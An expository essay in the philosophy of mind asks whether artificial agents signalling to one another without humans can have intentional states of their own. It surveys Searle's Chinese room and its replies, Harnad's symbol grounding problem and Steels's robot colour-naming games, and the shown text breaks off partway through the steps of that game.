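# Whether artificial agents interacting without humans can have intentional states of their own

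## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining in Boston is about Boston and its weather, and both a desire for coffee and the word "coffee" are about coffee. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental phenomena have this property and no physical phenomenon does. Philosophers who take minds to be physical cannot accept that no physical phenomenon has it, so they must explain which physical things can be about something, and how.

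In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) held that whatever a computer's states seem to be about, the aboutness is in the minds of the people who program and use the machine. His view is still disputed. Suppose the programmers and users leave, and artificial agents (robots, or programs that sense, act and send one another signals) carry on without them. The agents' states are then either about nothing or about something without human help.

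### Aboutness, content and error

In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) gives some everyday examples of intentionality: a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana; the stripe on a map that stands for the river there; and the needle of a fuel gauge. He adds the name "Zeus", which seems to belong on the list even though it has no bearer. So it helps to distinguish what a state is about, if anything, from its content, which is what the state represents, including what would make it correct. "Zeus" still has content. An intentional state is an agent's state that has intentionality, such as a belief, a desire or a perception.

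If someone believes that a shop is open when it is shut, the belief is about the shop but misrepresents it. Many philosophers treat the possibility of such error as a requirement for representation. An observer can infer fire from smoke, but the smoke is never mistaken, whereas a speaker can say "fire" when nothing is burning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* bases the requirement on this contrast, stating that arguably nothing can represent unless it can misrepresent.

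Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopping list to distinguish two kinds of error. A shopper fills his basket from a list, and a detective who follows him writes down what he puts in it. The two lists may be identical, but if a list and the basket differ, the shopper's mistake is in the basket and the detective's is in the list. Beliefs and perceptions work like the detective's list, and desires and intentions work like the shopper's. A signal between robots could be a report ("there is a charger on the left") or a command ("go left"), so "correct" has to cover both a true report and a command that the receiver carries out.

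An intentional state is one that is about something. Intending to finish an article is an intentional state, but so are believing, fearing and seeing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection between intentionality and intending peripheral. Whether a robot's state is about a charging station is therefore a separate question from whether the robot has plans.

Intentionality is also not the same as consciousness. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), counts a pain as conscious but not about anything, whereas hearing a knock at the door is both conscious and about something. (Speaks mentions the reply that people feel a pain somewhere in the body, so perhaps it is about that part.) A person can also have a belief while unconscious, since someone in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. This doesn't settle whether a thing that is never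 conscious could have beliefs. Searle thinks one can fully understand intentionality only through its relation to consciousness, but that is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle distinguishes three cases with sentences about thirst. Someone who has had nothing to drink all day and says "I am thirsty" is reporting a state that includes a desire to drink, and they have that state however anyone interprets them. This is original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic". The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but the same letters might have meant something else or nothing. Its intentionality is derived because its meaning comes from the people who use it. Someone who says "My lawn is thirsty" is speaking figuratively. The lawn lacks water, and a person in that condition would be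 thirsty, but the speaker isn't attributing a desire to the lawn. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality.

Searle calls intentionality "intrinsic" when it is real, rather than merely apparent or conferred by other people's use. He doesn't mean anything mysterious by the word, though some readers have thought so. Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that one cannot explain in terms of other intentional phenomena. This definition still allows an explanation in terms of something else, such as causes or biological functions, and most recent theorists hope to give one. If no such explanation were possible, there would be little point in asking about robots, since nobody would know what to build or look for.

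Searle argues that without the as-if category everything would have a mind, since even a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that observers readily attribute intentionality even to minimal stimuli that move in the right way, and it concludes that intentional vocabulary by itself establishes nothing about the system. The same caution applies when people watch robots beep at each other.

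Writers disagree about whether simple devices have derived or as-if intentionality. Searle groups "the thermostat perceives changes in the temperature" with the thirsty lawn, an as-if case. Moisl, in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, calls the thermostat's intentionality derived, and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, takes the same view of a thermometer's output. Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify which part of the device we mean. The figures on the dial have derived intentionality, as printed words do, because they mean degrees only by being read that way. The thermostat has only as-if intentionality when we say it "wants" the room warm.

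### Three ways of depending on humans

An artificial agent may depend on people to make it, to keep it running and correct it, or to interpret it, that is, to take its states and signals to mean one thing rather than another. These three kinds of dependence are easy to confuse, but comparing a book, a thermostat and a dog shows how they differ.

People write and print a book, but it can then lie in a cellar for a century without anyone keeping it running. Its meaning still depends on people, according to Harnad (1990), who uses the book in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* as a plain case of symbols whose meanings derive from the meanings in people's heads.

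People also built the thermostat, and they set and repair it. Its switching needs no interpreter, since the furnace still comes on in an empty house. But the absence of interpreters does not give the thermostat beliefs. If Searle is right, it is still only a switch, working unobserved. Harnad makes the related point that although one can describe the thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", nothing inside it represents that rule.

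A dog depends on people. Breeders shaped its ancestors, and its owner feeds, trains and scolds it. But its belief that there is food in the cupboard is still its own, and the belief does not change if the owner misreads the dog. Searle himself grants intentionality to dogs because one cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are visibly made of similar stuff to people.

So the presence or absence of humans does not by itself settle whether an agent has original intentionality. That depends on whether the content of its states derives from somebody else's beliefs and purposes. Building or maintaining an agent matters if it gives the agent's states content derived in this way, as it sometimes does. An engineer who writes a table pairing each signal with a meaning fixes what the agent's signals mean, while one who writes only a learning rule may fix much less. Existing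 software already differs in this way. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) contrasts older text generators, whose engineers designed each step so that the text would render the input data faithfully, with chatbots, whose sentences do not simply take their meanings from what the designers intended.

The question also requires separating the designer's language from the agents' own. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) calls the language in which agents communicate the agent object language, and the language in which a designer talks about them the agent meta-language. Its example is robots that build a space station and exchange simple requests, commands and reports. If a programmer writes a note in the code that signal 7 means "beam in place", the note belongs to the meta-language. It does not establish what signal 7 means among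 the robots, or whether it means anything among them.

The question is whether artificial agents that act on one another and on their surroundings, with no human taking part, could come to have states whose contents do not depend on what any designer, user or onlooker takes them to mean. A further question is whether a group of such agents could sustain those contents by itself.

### What "rudimentary" and "sustain" require

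Nobody expects the first such states to resemble a person's opinions about tax. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle replied with a long list of what real beliefs can be: strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. Rudimentary intentionality can do without that variety. The least it requires is a state that meets these conditions:

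1. It guides what the agent does.
2. It can be wrong.
3. No human interpreter sets the standard by which it is right or wrong.

Two robots work in a warehouse. One has a camera and emits a tone when it sees a free charging point on the left. The other has no camera; when it picks up the tone, its internal state changes and it turns left. One day the tone sounds and the second robot turns, but there is no charger. Its state guided its action, and something went wrong. Whether the state meets the third condition depends on what makes it mistaken. If the only ground for calling it mistaken is an entry in an engineer's notes, the condition fails, and the state has its content in the way a road sign does. The state meets the condition if the robots' own history of signalling and charging sets the standard, so that the state would still be mistaken had the engineer lost the notes or written something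 else in them.

The thermostat fails the same criterion. If a candle is held under it, it will shut off the furnace in a cold room, but this is an error only because people wanted the room warm. The book fails an earlier criterion because it does nothing. The dog that runs to the cupboard after its owner has moved the food meets all the criteria.

Each condition needs a qualification. Many intentional states never guide action, and Searle holds that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a mental state. The first condition is included because, if a state made no difference to what an artificial agent did, nobody would have a reason to assign it one content rather than another. The second requires more than breakdown, since a heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, but hearts are not about anything. The third excludes only human interpreters. Words have derived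 intentionality, which they get from speakers, and the tone might likewise get its meaning from states of the robots, in which case those states would need original intentionality and the tone would not. Searle could accept that the robots meet all three conditions and still deny that they have intentional states.

Sustaining intentionality means keeping the standard going over time. Suppose the engineers have left the warehouse for good. There must still be a difference between right and wrong uses of the tone, a robot that uses it wrongly must meet with some correction from the others or from the results, and a new robot must be able to learn it from those already there. The standard may change, as it does in human languages, so long as there is one at each stage. The group could sustain its own standard on power supplied by a human company, just as a dog keeps its beliefs while someone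 else buys the food. Nor would having its own solar panels guarantee success, since its signals could still drift until no robot responded to them in any settled way.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Harnad, a psychologist, asked a version of the question about a single system. A symbol system, in his sense, consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shape. An outsider can systematically assign meanings to the whole system. Harnad asked how that interpretation could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up characters only ever leads to more characters. Someone who already had a first language might manage it, as cryptologists have done with ancient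 scripts, but Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is like someone with no first language, who could not get started.

The usual answer was to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. In his own proposal, a system first forms analogue copies of its sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let it tell one input from another. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, so that it can sort them. "Horse" becomes the name of one of the resulting categories, and the system builds further symbols by combining grounded names. Neural networks were his candidate for the learning step. Symbol grounding means connecting a system's symbols to the world without relying on a human interpreter. It is disputed whether this gives the symbols original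 intentionality. Harnad's proposal also describes only one system, and a group might supply something that a single system lacks, such as other agents whose responses make a use of a name right or wrong.

Moisl, who sees no prospect of consensus on Searle's argument, proposes building models to see what can be learned from them. Such models would bear on widely differing positions. Searle holds that programs have no meanings of their own, because a person could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese and understand none of it (his "Chinese room"). Luc Steels, whose robots develop vocabularies together, holds that robots can make their own meanings. Teleosemantic theories tie content to what evolution or learning selected a state or signal to do, while other philosophers tie it to standards of correctness that a community upholds. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original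 and derived intentionality, in people as well as machines. Others require that an agent be alive or conscious. Much of the disagreement concerns three questions: how much of the agents' meaning their designers put in, how an experimenter can tell what a signal means to the agents and not just to the experimenter, and whether agents built from language models, which learned from human text, can mean anything to one another without relying on what the words mean to people.

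## Searle's case that programs talking to programs mean nothing

Searle's argument began as an attack on a claim about single computers. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader would say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could print the same answer because it held a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

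### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room.

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is so many squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules pick out symbols by their shape alone.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
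4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

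A better program would not help, because a person could carry out the steps of any formal program without knowing what they were for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese. It follows from these premises that strong AI is false.

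Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out a wider argument as a series of axioms:

- Computer programs are formal, or syntactic: they consist of rules for handling symbols by shape.
- Human minds have contents, or semantics.
- Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor guarantees it.

It follows that programs alone neither constitute minds nor guarantee them. Searle uses the Chinese room to support the third axiom. He then adds a fourth, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's.

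Searle accepts that machines can think, since people are, in his view, machines that think. A machine with nerve cells enough like ours would think too, because duplicating the causes duplicates the effects. Martians could have intentionality with brains made of different stuff, and for all anyone knows silicon chips or vacuum tubes would also work; in 1990 he called the matter "up for grabs". He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. An artefact with the relevant causal powers would have a mind, and his argument allows several such artefacts to mean things to one another.

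### Syntax and semantics

Discussions of machine meaning often treat four of Searle's objections as one: syntax is not sufficient for semantics, computation is relative to an observer, a simulation is not the thing simulated, and only a system with causal powers equal to the brain's has intentionality. They need separate treatment because a group of agents might avoid one objection but not another.

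The Chinese room directly supports only the objection about syntax. To show that a program leaves the meaning of its symbols open, Searle supposes that he gets bored in the room and decides to read the symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone else looks in through the window and takes them for predictions about the stock market. Searle shuffles the symbols exactly as before, and nothing in the shuffling favours one reading over the others. The programmers had Chinese in mind, but their intention isn't part of the program. Searle thinks there is no limit to such readings. This is probably an exaggeration, since a long text that makes sense as Chinese would seldom make sense as chess under any simple scheme, but he needs only one rival reading to make his point.

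Neither of these papers deals with programs that send one another messages, but the argument extends easily to them. A second man with a second rule book could sit in another locked room, connected to the first by a slot. The two men could exchange Chinese notes for years without either learning what any of them means. In the original story, Chinese speakers outside the room understood the notes, but here nobody does. On Searle's view, this further weakens the case for meaning, because once the last user has left, any meaning in the programs' messages can come only from their programmers' intentions.

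### Computation and the observer

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. He questioned that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division. He compared computers with carburettors, which are defined by a physical effect they produce and so can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons. He argued that a device counts as a computer because someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states, which means that pigeons could serve as one. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had already described pigeons pecking as a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described. Searle concluded that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

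This address contains two arguments, as Preston points out in a paper on it. One is that computation becomes trivial if every large enough object runs every program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good answer from the philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers, who argue that a program also determines what the machine would have done if things had gone differently. If the typist had pressed another key, a computer running WordStar would have shown another letter, but nothing like that is true of the wall. John Haugeland adds that a symbol has to be something a system can reliably write and read back. Searle was ready to give up the wall example, since he thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude it.

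He did not give up the other argument, on which syntax is not a physical feature like mass, and so exists only for someone who treats physical events as symbols. Georges Rey replies that this doesn't follow. Physics has no definition of syntactic properties, but that does not make them depend on an observer. (It has no definition of a kidney either.)

Suppose the second warehouse robot turns left when it detects the tone and goes straight when it detects a forklift's beep. The tone and the beep then affect that robot differently, whether or not anyone is watching, and the two machines meet Haugeland's requirement of writing and reading. Searle would say that we are still the ones who call the tone a symbol, and that the robots cannot stand in for the observer, since an observer in his sense already has a mind. That may be so, but the left turn does not depend on an observer. The robots can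 have a signal without a human to pick it out, though this does not show that the signal is about a charger.

### Simulation

Searle argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down or a simulated rainstorm to drench us. In 1990 he added that you cannot digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. On this view, if the inhabitants of a simulated village warn one another of wolves, the warnings are only simulated, like the wolves.

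Some imitations, however, are the real thing. An artificial heart pumps blood, and a robot with legs arguably walks. Chalmers proposes a rule for sorting the cases: a simulation of X is an X when being an X depends only on how a system's parts are functionally organised. Rain fails this condition because rain has to be wet. Searle and his opponents disagree about whether a warning is like rain or depends on organisation alone, so the examples of fire and rain cannot settle the dispute. They also have little bearing on robots in a real warehouse. A robot that carries a crate across the floor really carries it, whether or not it knows what it is doing.

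### Causal powers

Searle regards intentionality as a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its specific biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. He illustrates a causal account with certain kinds of thirst, which come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus when triggered by a peptide called angiotensin II. He doesn't insist that other systems use the same mechanism. An electric engine must produce at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but it can produce that power differently.

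Searle also doesn't say which of the brain's powers matter. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, the companion article in the same issue of Scientific American, point out that an artificial mind wouldn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting or to harbour slow viruses. They think experiments should determine which powers are relevant, and they cite the silicon retina and cochlea that Carver Mead's group built at the California Institute of Technology. These chips respond to real light and sound, with output much like that of the organs they copy, and use no neurochemicals. The Churchlands admit that the retina sees nothing, since it has no artificial brain to send its output to. So the chips show that one stage of processing doesn't need neurochemicals, but they don't show what intentionality needs.

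Messages change what agents do but not what the agents consist of. If each agent lacks the relevant powers, it is hard to see why talking to the others would supply them. Still, a single neuron lacks the power to understand English, and a brain full of neurons has it, so Searle cannot rule out on grounds of logic alone that a group has powers its members lack. (He has a separate theory of collective intentionality, but it starts from individuals who already have minds.)

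### The robot reply

Schank's program only took in and produced typed sentences. One obvious suggestion was to put the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see and arms and legs to act, so that its symbols would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle first replies that anyone who suggests this has given up strong AI, by conceding that understanding takes more than handling formal symbols. Then he imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he gives out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. He is the robot's homunculus, the little man in its head, except that he has no idea what is going on. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only as a result of its wiring and program.

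Searle could do the same inside the second robot in the warehouse. When a slip with a squiggle on it arrives, he looks it up and pushes out a slip with a squoggle. The robot's wheels turn left, though he has never heard of the charger.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended computational theories of thought, agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough to have beliefs, but he thought a computer in a robot might have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. Searle's thought experiment shows only that someone who sits between the robot's camera and its wheels, and sees nothing but slips of paper, will not find out what they mean. A connection that runs through a man with a rule book is evidently not the right one, but it is a fallacy to infer that no connection would do. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were.

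### The Chinese gym

By 1990 many researchers had turned to neural networks, in which large numbers of simple units work at the same time and learning changes the strength of the connections between them. The Churchlands thought these networks were much better candidates for minds than the old rule-following programs. Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and who each do the work of one or a few of the network's nodes and connections. With suitable adjustments, the men together produce correct answers to Chinese questions. None of them knows Chinese, and Searle holds that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

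Others had already used crowds this way. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, under the name Dneprov, published a story about 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium who pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons firing in a brain.

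Churchland and Churchland did not think it mattered that none of the men in Searle's gym understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English either. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so they calculated that a faithful copy with one person per connection would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 earths. They expected that such a system would think, though slowly, if someone built it.

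Searle grants that a big enough gym might have mental features that no single man in it has, but he says computation could not be the reason. Whatever a parallel machine can compute, a serial machine can compute one step at a time. The man in the room could therefore carry out the gym's whole computation, and if the computation alone doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the gym understand it either. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that a man's failure to understand Chinese while simulating a network doesn't show that the network fails to understand it. He also cites a result by Siegelmann and Sontag that a Turing machine cannot simulate certain networks whose connection strengths are arbitrary real numbers. That result does little to support the case for agents that run on ordinary digital hardware, which stores each connection strength to a limited number of digits.

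The people in Searle's gym each do a fragment of one speaker's processing. They have no tasks of their own and nothing to tell one another, so they are not a society. Artificial agents that develop signals each have a whole program, with their own observations and actions, and a defender of such agents could say that the gym is the wrong comparison.

### A society that one man could run by hand

Searle does not make the following argument in his 1980 and 1990 papers, but it can be reconstructed from his claim that serial and parallel machines are computationally equivalent.

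Take a simulation with *n* agents. Let *w* be the state of the simulated world, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> the agents' internal states, and *m* the messages from the previous round. In each round an agent's program takes the agent's old state, what the agent observes of *w*, and the messages it has received. From these it computes a new state, an action and a new message. Another piece of code computes the new *w* from the old one and the agents' actions. Now write everything in one long list, *S* = (*w*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, *m*). All the pieces of code together make up a single rule *F*, which turns the list for one round into the list for the next:

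*S*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *F*(*S*<sub>*t*</sub>)

So the society and its world are one program. Searle could run it with a pencil, working through the agents in turn and setting new messages aside until the round was finished. If the agents choose at random, he would need a table of random digits. If they learn, the numbers that change are part of their states, and the rule for changing them is part of *F*. After some thousands of rounds, the agents settle on one signal for food and another for danger. Searle has only been doing arithmetic, so he does not know that there are any agents. The "food" is also a numeral, which he could interpret as a chess bishop.

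Adding agents makes the system larger and its rules more complicated, but the system is still a program. If running a program is never enough for meaning, then running one that contains a thousand talking agents is not enough either. It also does not matter that nobody gave the agents their signals, because Searle's argument does not depend on where the rules came from.

This seems to be the best case available to Searle's side against meaning in a simulated society, and it is no better than the original Chinese room argument. If we can't infer anything from the man's ignorance about whether the room understands, we can't infer anything from it about the society either. The fact that many things add up to one program doesn't by itself count against meaning, because Searle accepts that people also fit the description of any number of programs, and people do mean things when they talk.

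### Robots with a real floor under them

In the warehouse, the world is not part of the program. Searle could do the computing for every robot, one at a time, perhaps by radio. He could not do the charger's work, because the charger delivers current to a battery rather than computing its flow. The rule *F* covered the whole simulated society only because the food and the danger were numbers. Real robots are subject to causes that no rule book contains, and the equivalence of serial and parallel machines does not extend to those causes, because it holds only for computations.

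The chess game argument also has less force here. An onlooker could interpret the tone as a bishop's move, but the robot still drives to a charger when the tone sounds, and if there is no charger, its battery runs down. Luc Steels bases his own case on robots that act together on real objects.

Searle developed his reply against a more elaborate robot, which has a computer simulation of a whole brain in its head and behaves just like a person. He says that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with intentionality if we knew nothing more about it. If we then learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, we would think it "an ingenious mechanical dummy". The robot would then differ from a dog, because a formal program would explain its behaviour without any mental states.

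But a complete explanation of the robot's behaviour would have to include the chargers as well as its program and, if the robots had learned their signals, which past uses of the tone had led to a charged battery. Searle may be right that none of this amounts to a mind, but the reason would have to come from his claim about causal powers, because his claim about syntax does not apply to things outside the program, such as the chargers.

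### The systems reply and the virtual mind

The most common answer to the Chinese room is that the whole system of man, rules, paper and symbols understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. He is only a part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. Searle argues that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either.

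This is too quick, because a person can contain something without sharing its abilities. Copeland's example is that modules in our minds solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper. Searle does consider whether the man contains a separate subsystem for Chinese. He answers that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His opponents will say that this assumes what he has to prove.

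Searle's demand for a reason to believe that a subsystem understands Chinese is harder to meet. The only reason he finds is that the input and output match a native speaker's and a program connects them. By that standard, he says, the stomach would also understand something, since at some level of description it processes information.

Agents that have developed their own signals have no native speaker to match, so Searle cannot accuse their defenders of relying on the Turing test, under which a computer counts as intelligent if its conversation passes for a person's. The defenders need another reason to think that the agents mean anything, and that reason must not also apply to things without minds, such as stomachs.

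Other critics drop the claim that the system understands. In 1980, Marvin Minsky and, separately, Aaron Sloman and his co-author Croucher suggested that a running program might create a mind distinct from both the operator and the machine as a whole, much as one games console can run several characters. David Cole later developed this "virtual mind" reply. If the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. The program might also take questions in Korean, with the Chinese and Korean answers expressing different memories and each answerer denying that it knows the other's language. If there are minds here, there are two, and neither can be Searle's, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands it.

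The reply fits a simulated society better than it fits the Chinese room. Agent 3 has seen the wolf and agent 7 has not, so their states differ, and neither state belongs to the man running the program by hand.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds the idea very implausible. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India and cannot believe that a disembodied understanding would exist there without affecting the consciousness of the people who do the work. Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never adequately answered the virtual-mind reply. Maudlin seems right that the man's failure to understand doesn't show that nothing else understands. But the reply only leaves open the possibility of other minds, without giving any reason to think they exist, and Searle can still ask what makes agent 3's state about a wolf and not about a bishop.

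### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but they argue that he is not entitled to his third axiom, that syntax is insufficient for semantics. In their view, the axiom nearly restates his conclusion, and the thought experiment makes it look obvious without establishing it. They construct a parallel argument from the premises that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. The conclusion is that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

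The Churchlands argue that the Chinese room, where we can find no understanding, shows nothing about meaning, just as a dark room shows nothing about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light and electromagnetic waves are identical. Someone could have objected soon afterward that a man pumping a bar magnet up and down in a dark room should, according to Maxwell, be making electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. Maxwell was still right, because the man does make waves, but he moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup> for anyone to see them.

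Searle answers that the cases are not alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could discover that those effects include light. Symbols, considered only as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing further to discover about 0s and 1s. He adds that if "syntax" means the abstract pattern, it has no causal powers and the comparison with magnetism fails. If it means the hardware that carries the pattern, it does have causal powers, such as those that make his own computers give off heat and a hum. He sees no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness too, though he thinks the idea is scientifically out of the question. But a defender of strong AI cannot appeal to the hardware, because strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant.

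This argument works against strong AI as Searle defines it. But someone who thinks interacting agents can mean things is free to choose the hardware, because their claim is about the running machine and what it does. Chalmers makes the same point with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody's reasoning fails because it treats the process of following a recipe as if it were only the recipe. Searle would reply that flour and butter have the power to make a cake but silicon may lack the power to make a mind, which returns the argument to causal powers.

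### Questions for interacting agents

- On syntax: what, besides the rules that connect signals with other signals, makes a signal about chargers and not about chess? Saying that a camera connects it to the world is not enough, because the man in the robot had a camera too.
- On the observer: which facts about the agents make one of their states a signal, with that content, if no outsider counts it as one? An answer may not help itself to other agents who already understand.
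- On simulation: does being about something depend only on how a system is organised? If it does, a simulated society could qualify. If not, only agents with real chargers, or real wolves, are still in the running.
- On causal powers: which powers does a system need for intentionality, and can agents gain them by dealing with one another, or must each agent have them before it sends its first signal?

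## Steels's case that robots can make their own meanings together

In Searle's robot story, somebody outside the robot wrote the rule book. Luc Steels, who built talking robots at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, thinks this is the part that matters. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) argues that symbols can belong to a robot if the robot works out for itself what they stand for. He reports that groups of robots have done this by playing games with one another, so he declares Harnad's problem solved.

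### What Steels accepts from Searle

Steels calls a symbol grounded when there is a method for deciding whether an object fits the concept that goes with the symbol. For "ball", the method might be a program that picks out round things in a camera image. He leaves aside words such as "serendipity", which have no such method. By this definition, robots had grounded symbols well before Searle's paper. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It looked around, built a model of the room, used the model to interpret the sentence, made a plan and carried it out, though slowly and with the limited computing power of the time.

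Steels suspects that Searle's objections came partly from not knowing about machines like Shakey, but he grants the criticism that the robot's semantics "came from us, humans." Nils Nilsson and Shakey's other designers had decided what would count as "big" or as a pyramid, and they had programmed the links between words and images. Steels concludes that the Chinese room argument makes sense only as the claim that computers cannot generate their own semantics, whereas brains can. An experimenter can test that claim by building agents with no categories or words and seeing whether they develop any.

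By the late 1970s, the methods that worked were too complicated and too dependent on context for researchers to keep writing the links by hand, so they turned to supervised learning. A person shows the system examples and counterexamples of, say, "red", and the system adjusts itself until it sorts new cases the same way. Deb Roy and his collaborators taught a robot with a camera to use words by pairing example sentences with example situations. Steels admires this work but believes it will never solve the problem. The robot finds its own method for recognising red things, but the teacher chose the examples, and both the word and the boundary between red and orange came from the teacher's language.

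A child also learns "red" from people who already have the word, and nobody concludes that the child's beliefs about red things are really its parents' beliefs. A robot could likewise fail Steels's test and still have beliefs of its own, so the test is stricter than original intentionality requires. Passing it does at least remove one suspicion, that the robot's symbols mean something only because its teachers' words did.

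Steels also holds that a meaning is a distinction that matters to an agent in something it is doing. For a forager, colour is meaningful if it separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, but if only shape separates them, shape is meaningful instead. On this view, storing a number is not enough to give it meaning. The agent needs a task, an environment, and interactions with that environment that help it complete the task.

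### The colour guessing game

In Steels's Talking Heads experiment, agents played a guessing game. Using cameras that could pan and tilt, they looked at a white board with shapes on it. One agent chose a shape and gave a verbal hint, and another tried to guess the shape. The VUB Artificial Intelligence Lab, Steels's laboratory in Brussels, explains that a hint like "the red one" is enough if only one shape is red, but the speaker has to be more precise if there is both a red triangle and a red square. People gave the agents no categories or words to start with.

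Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, describe a version about colour in enough detail for a reader to program it. Their aim was practical, since engineers who send robots to a distant planet can't know in advance which categories the robots will need. The colours came from 1,269 Munsell chips, standard painted samples that anthropologists use to study colour words. The agent receives three numbers for each chip, which give its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between yellow and blue.

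A category is a small network that responds most strongly to one colour, its prototype, and more weakly to colours further away. If the prototype is *m*, the response to a colour *x* is

*z*(*x*) = exp(−½ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ((*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*<sub>*i*</sub>) / σ)<sup>2</sup>)

where *i* runs over the three numbers and σ, which Steels and Belpaeme set to 10, fixes how fast the response falls off. The prototype itself gets a response of 1, a colour 10 units away gets about 0.61, and a colour 30 units away gets about 0.01. A category can acquire several prototypes, and its response is then a weighted sum of theirs. The agent puts each colour in whichever of its categories responds most.

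Every agent begins with no categories and no words. A round goes as follows:

1. Two agents see the same few chips, typically four. One of them, the speaker, has one chip as its topic, which the hearer doesn't know.
2. The speaker looks for a category that the topic falls in and the other chips do not.
3. If it has none, the round fails. The speaker then adds a new category with the topic as its prototype or, if it already succeeds at least 95% of the time, adds a prototype to the category that came closest.
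4. If it has one, it utters the word with the strongest link to that category. If there is no such word yet, it strings random syllables together, such as "wabado", and links the result to the category with a strength of 0.5.
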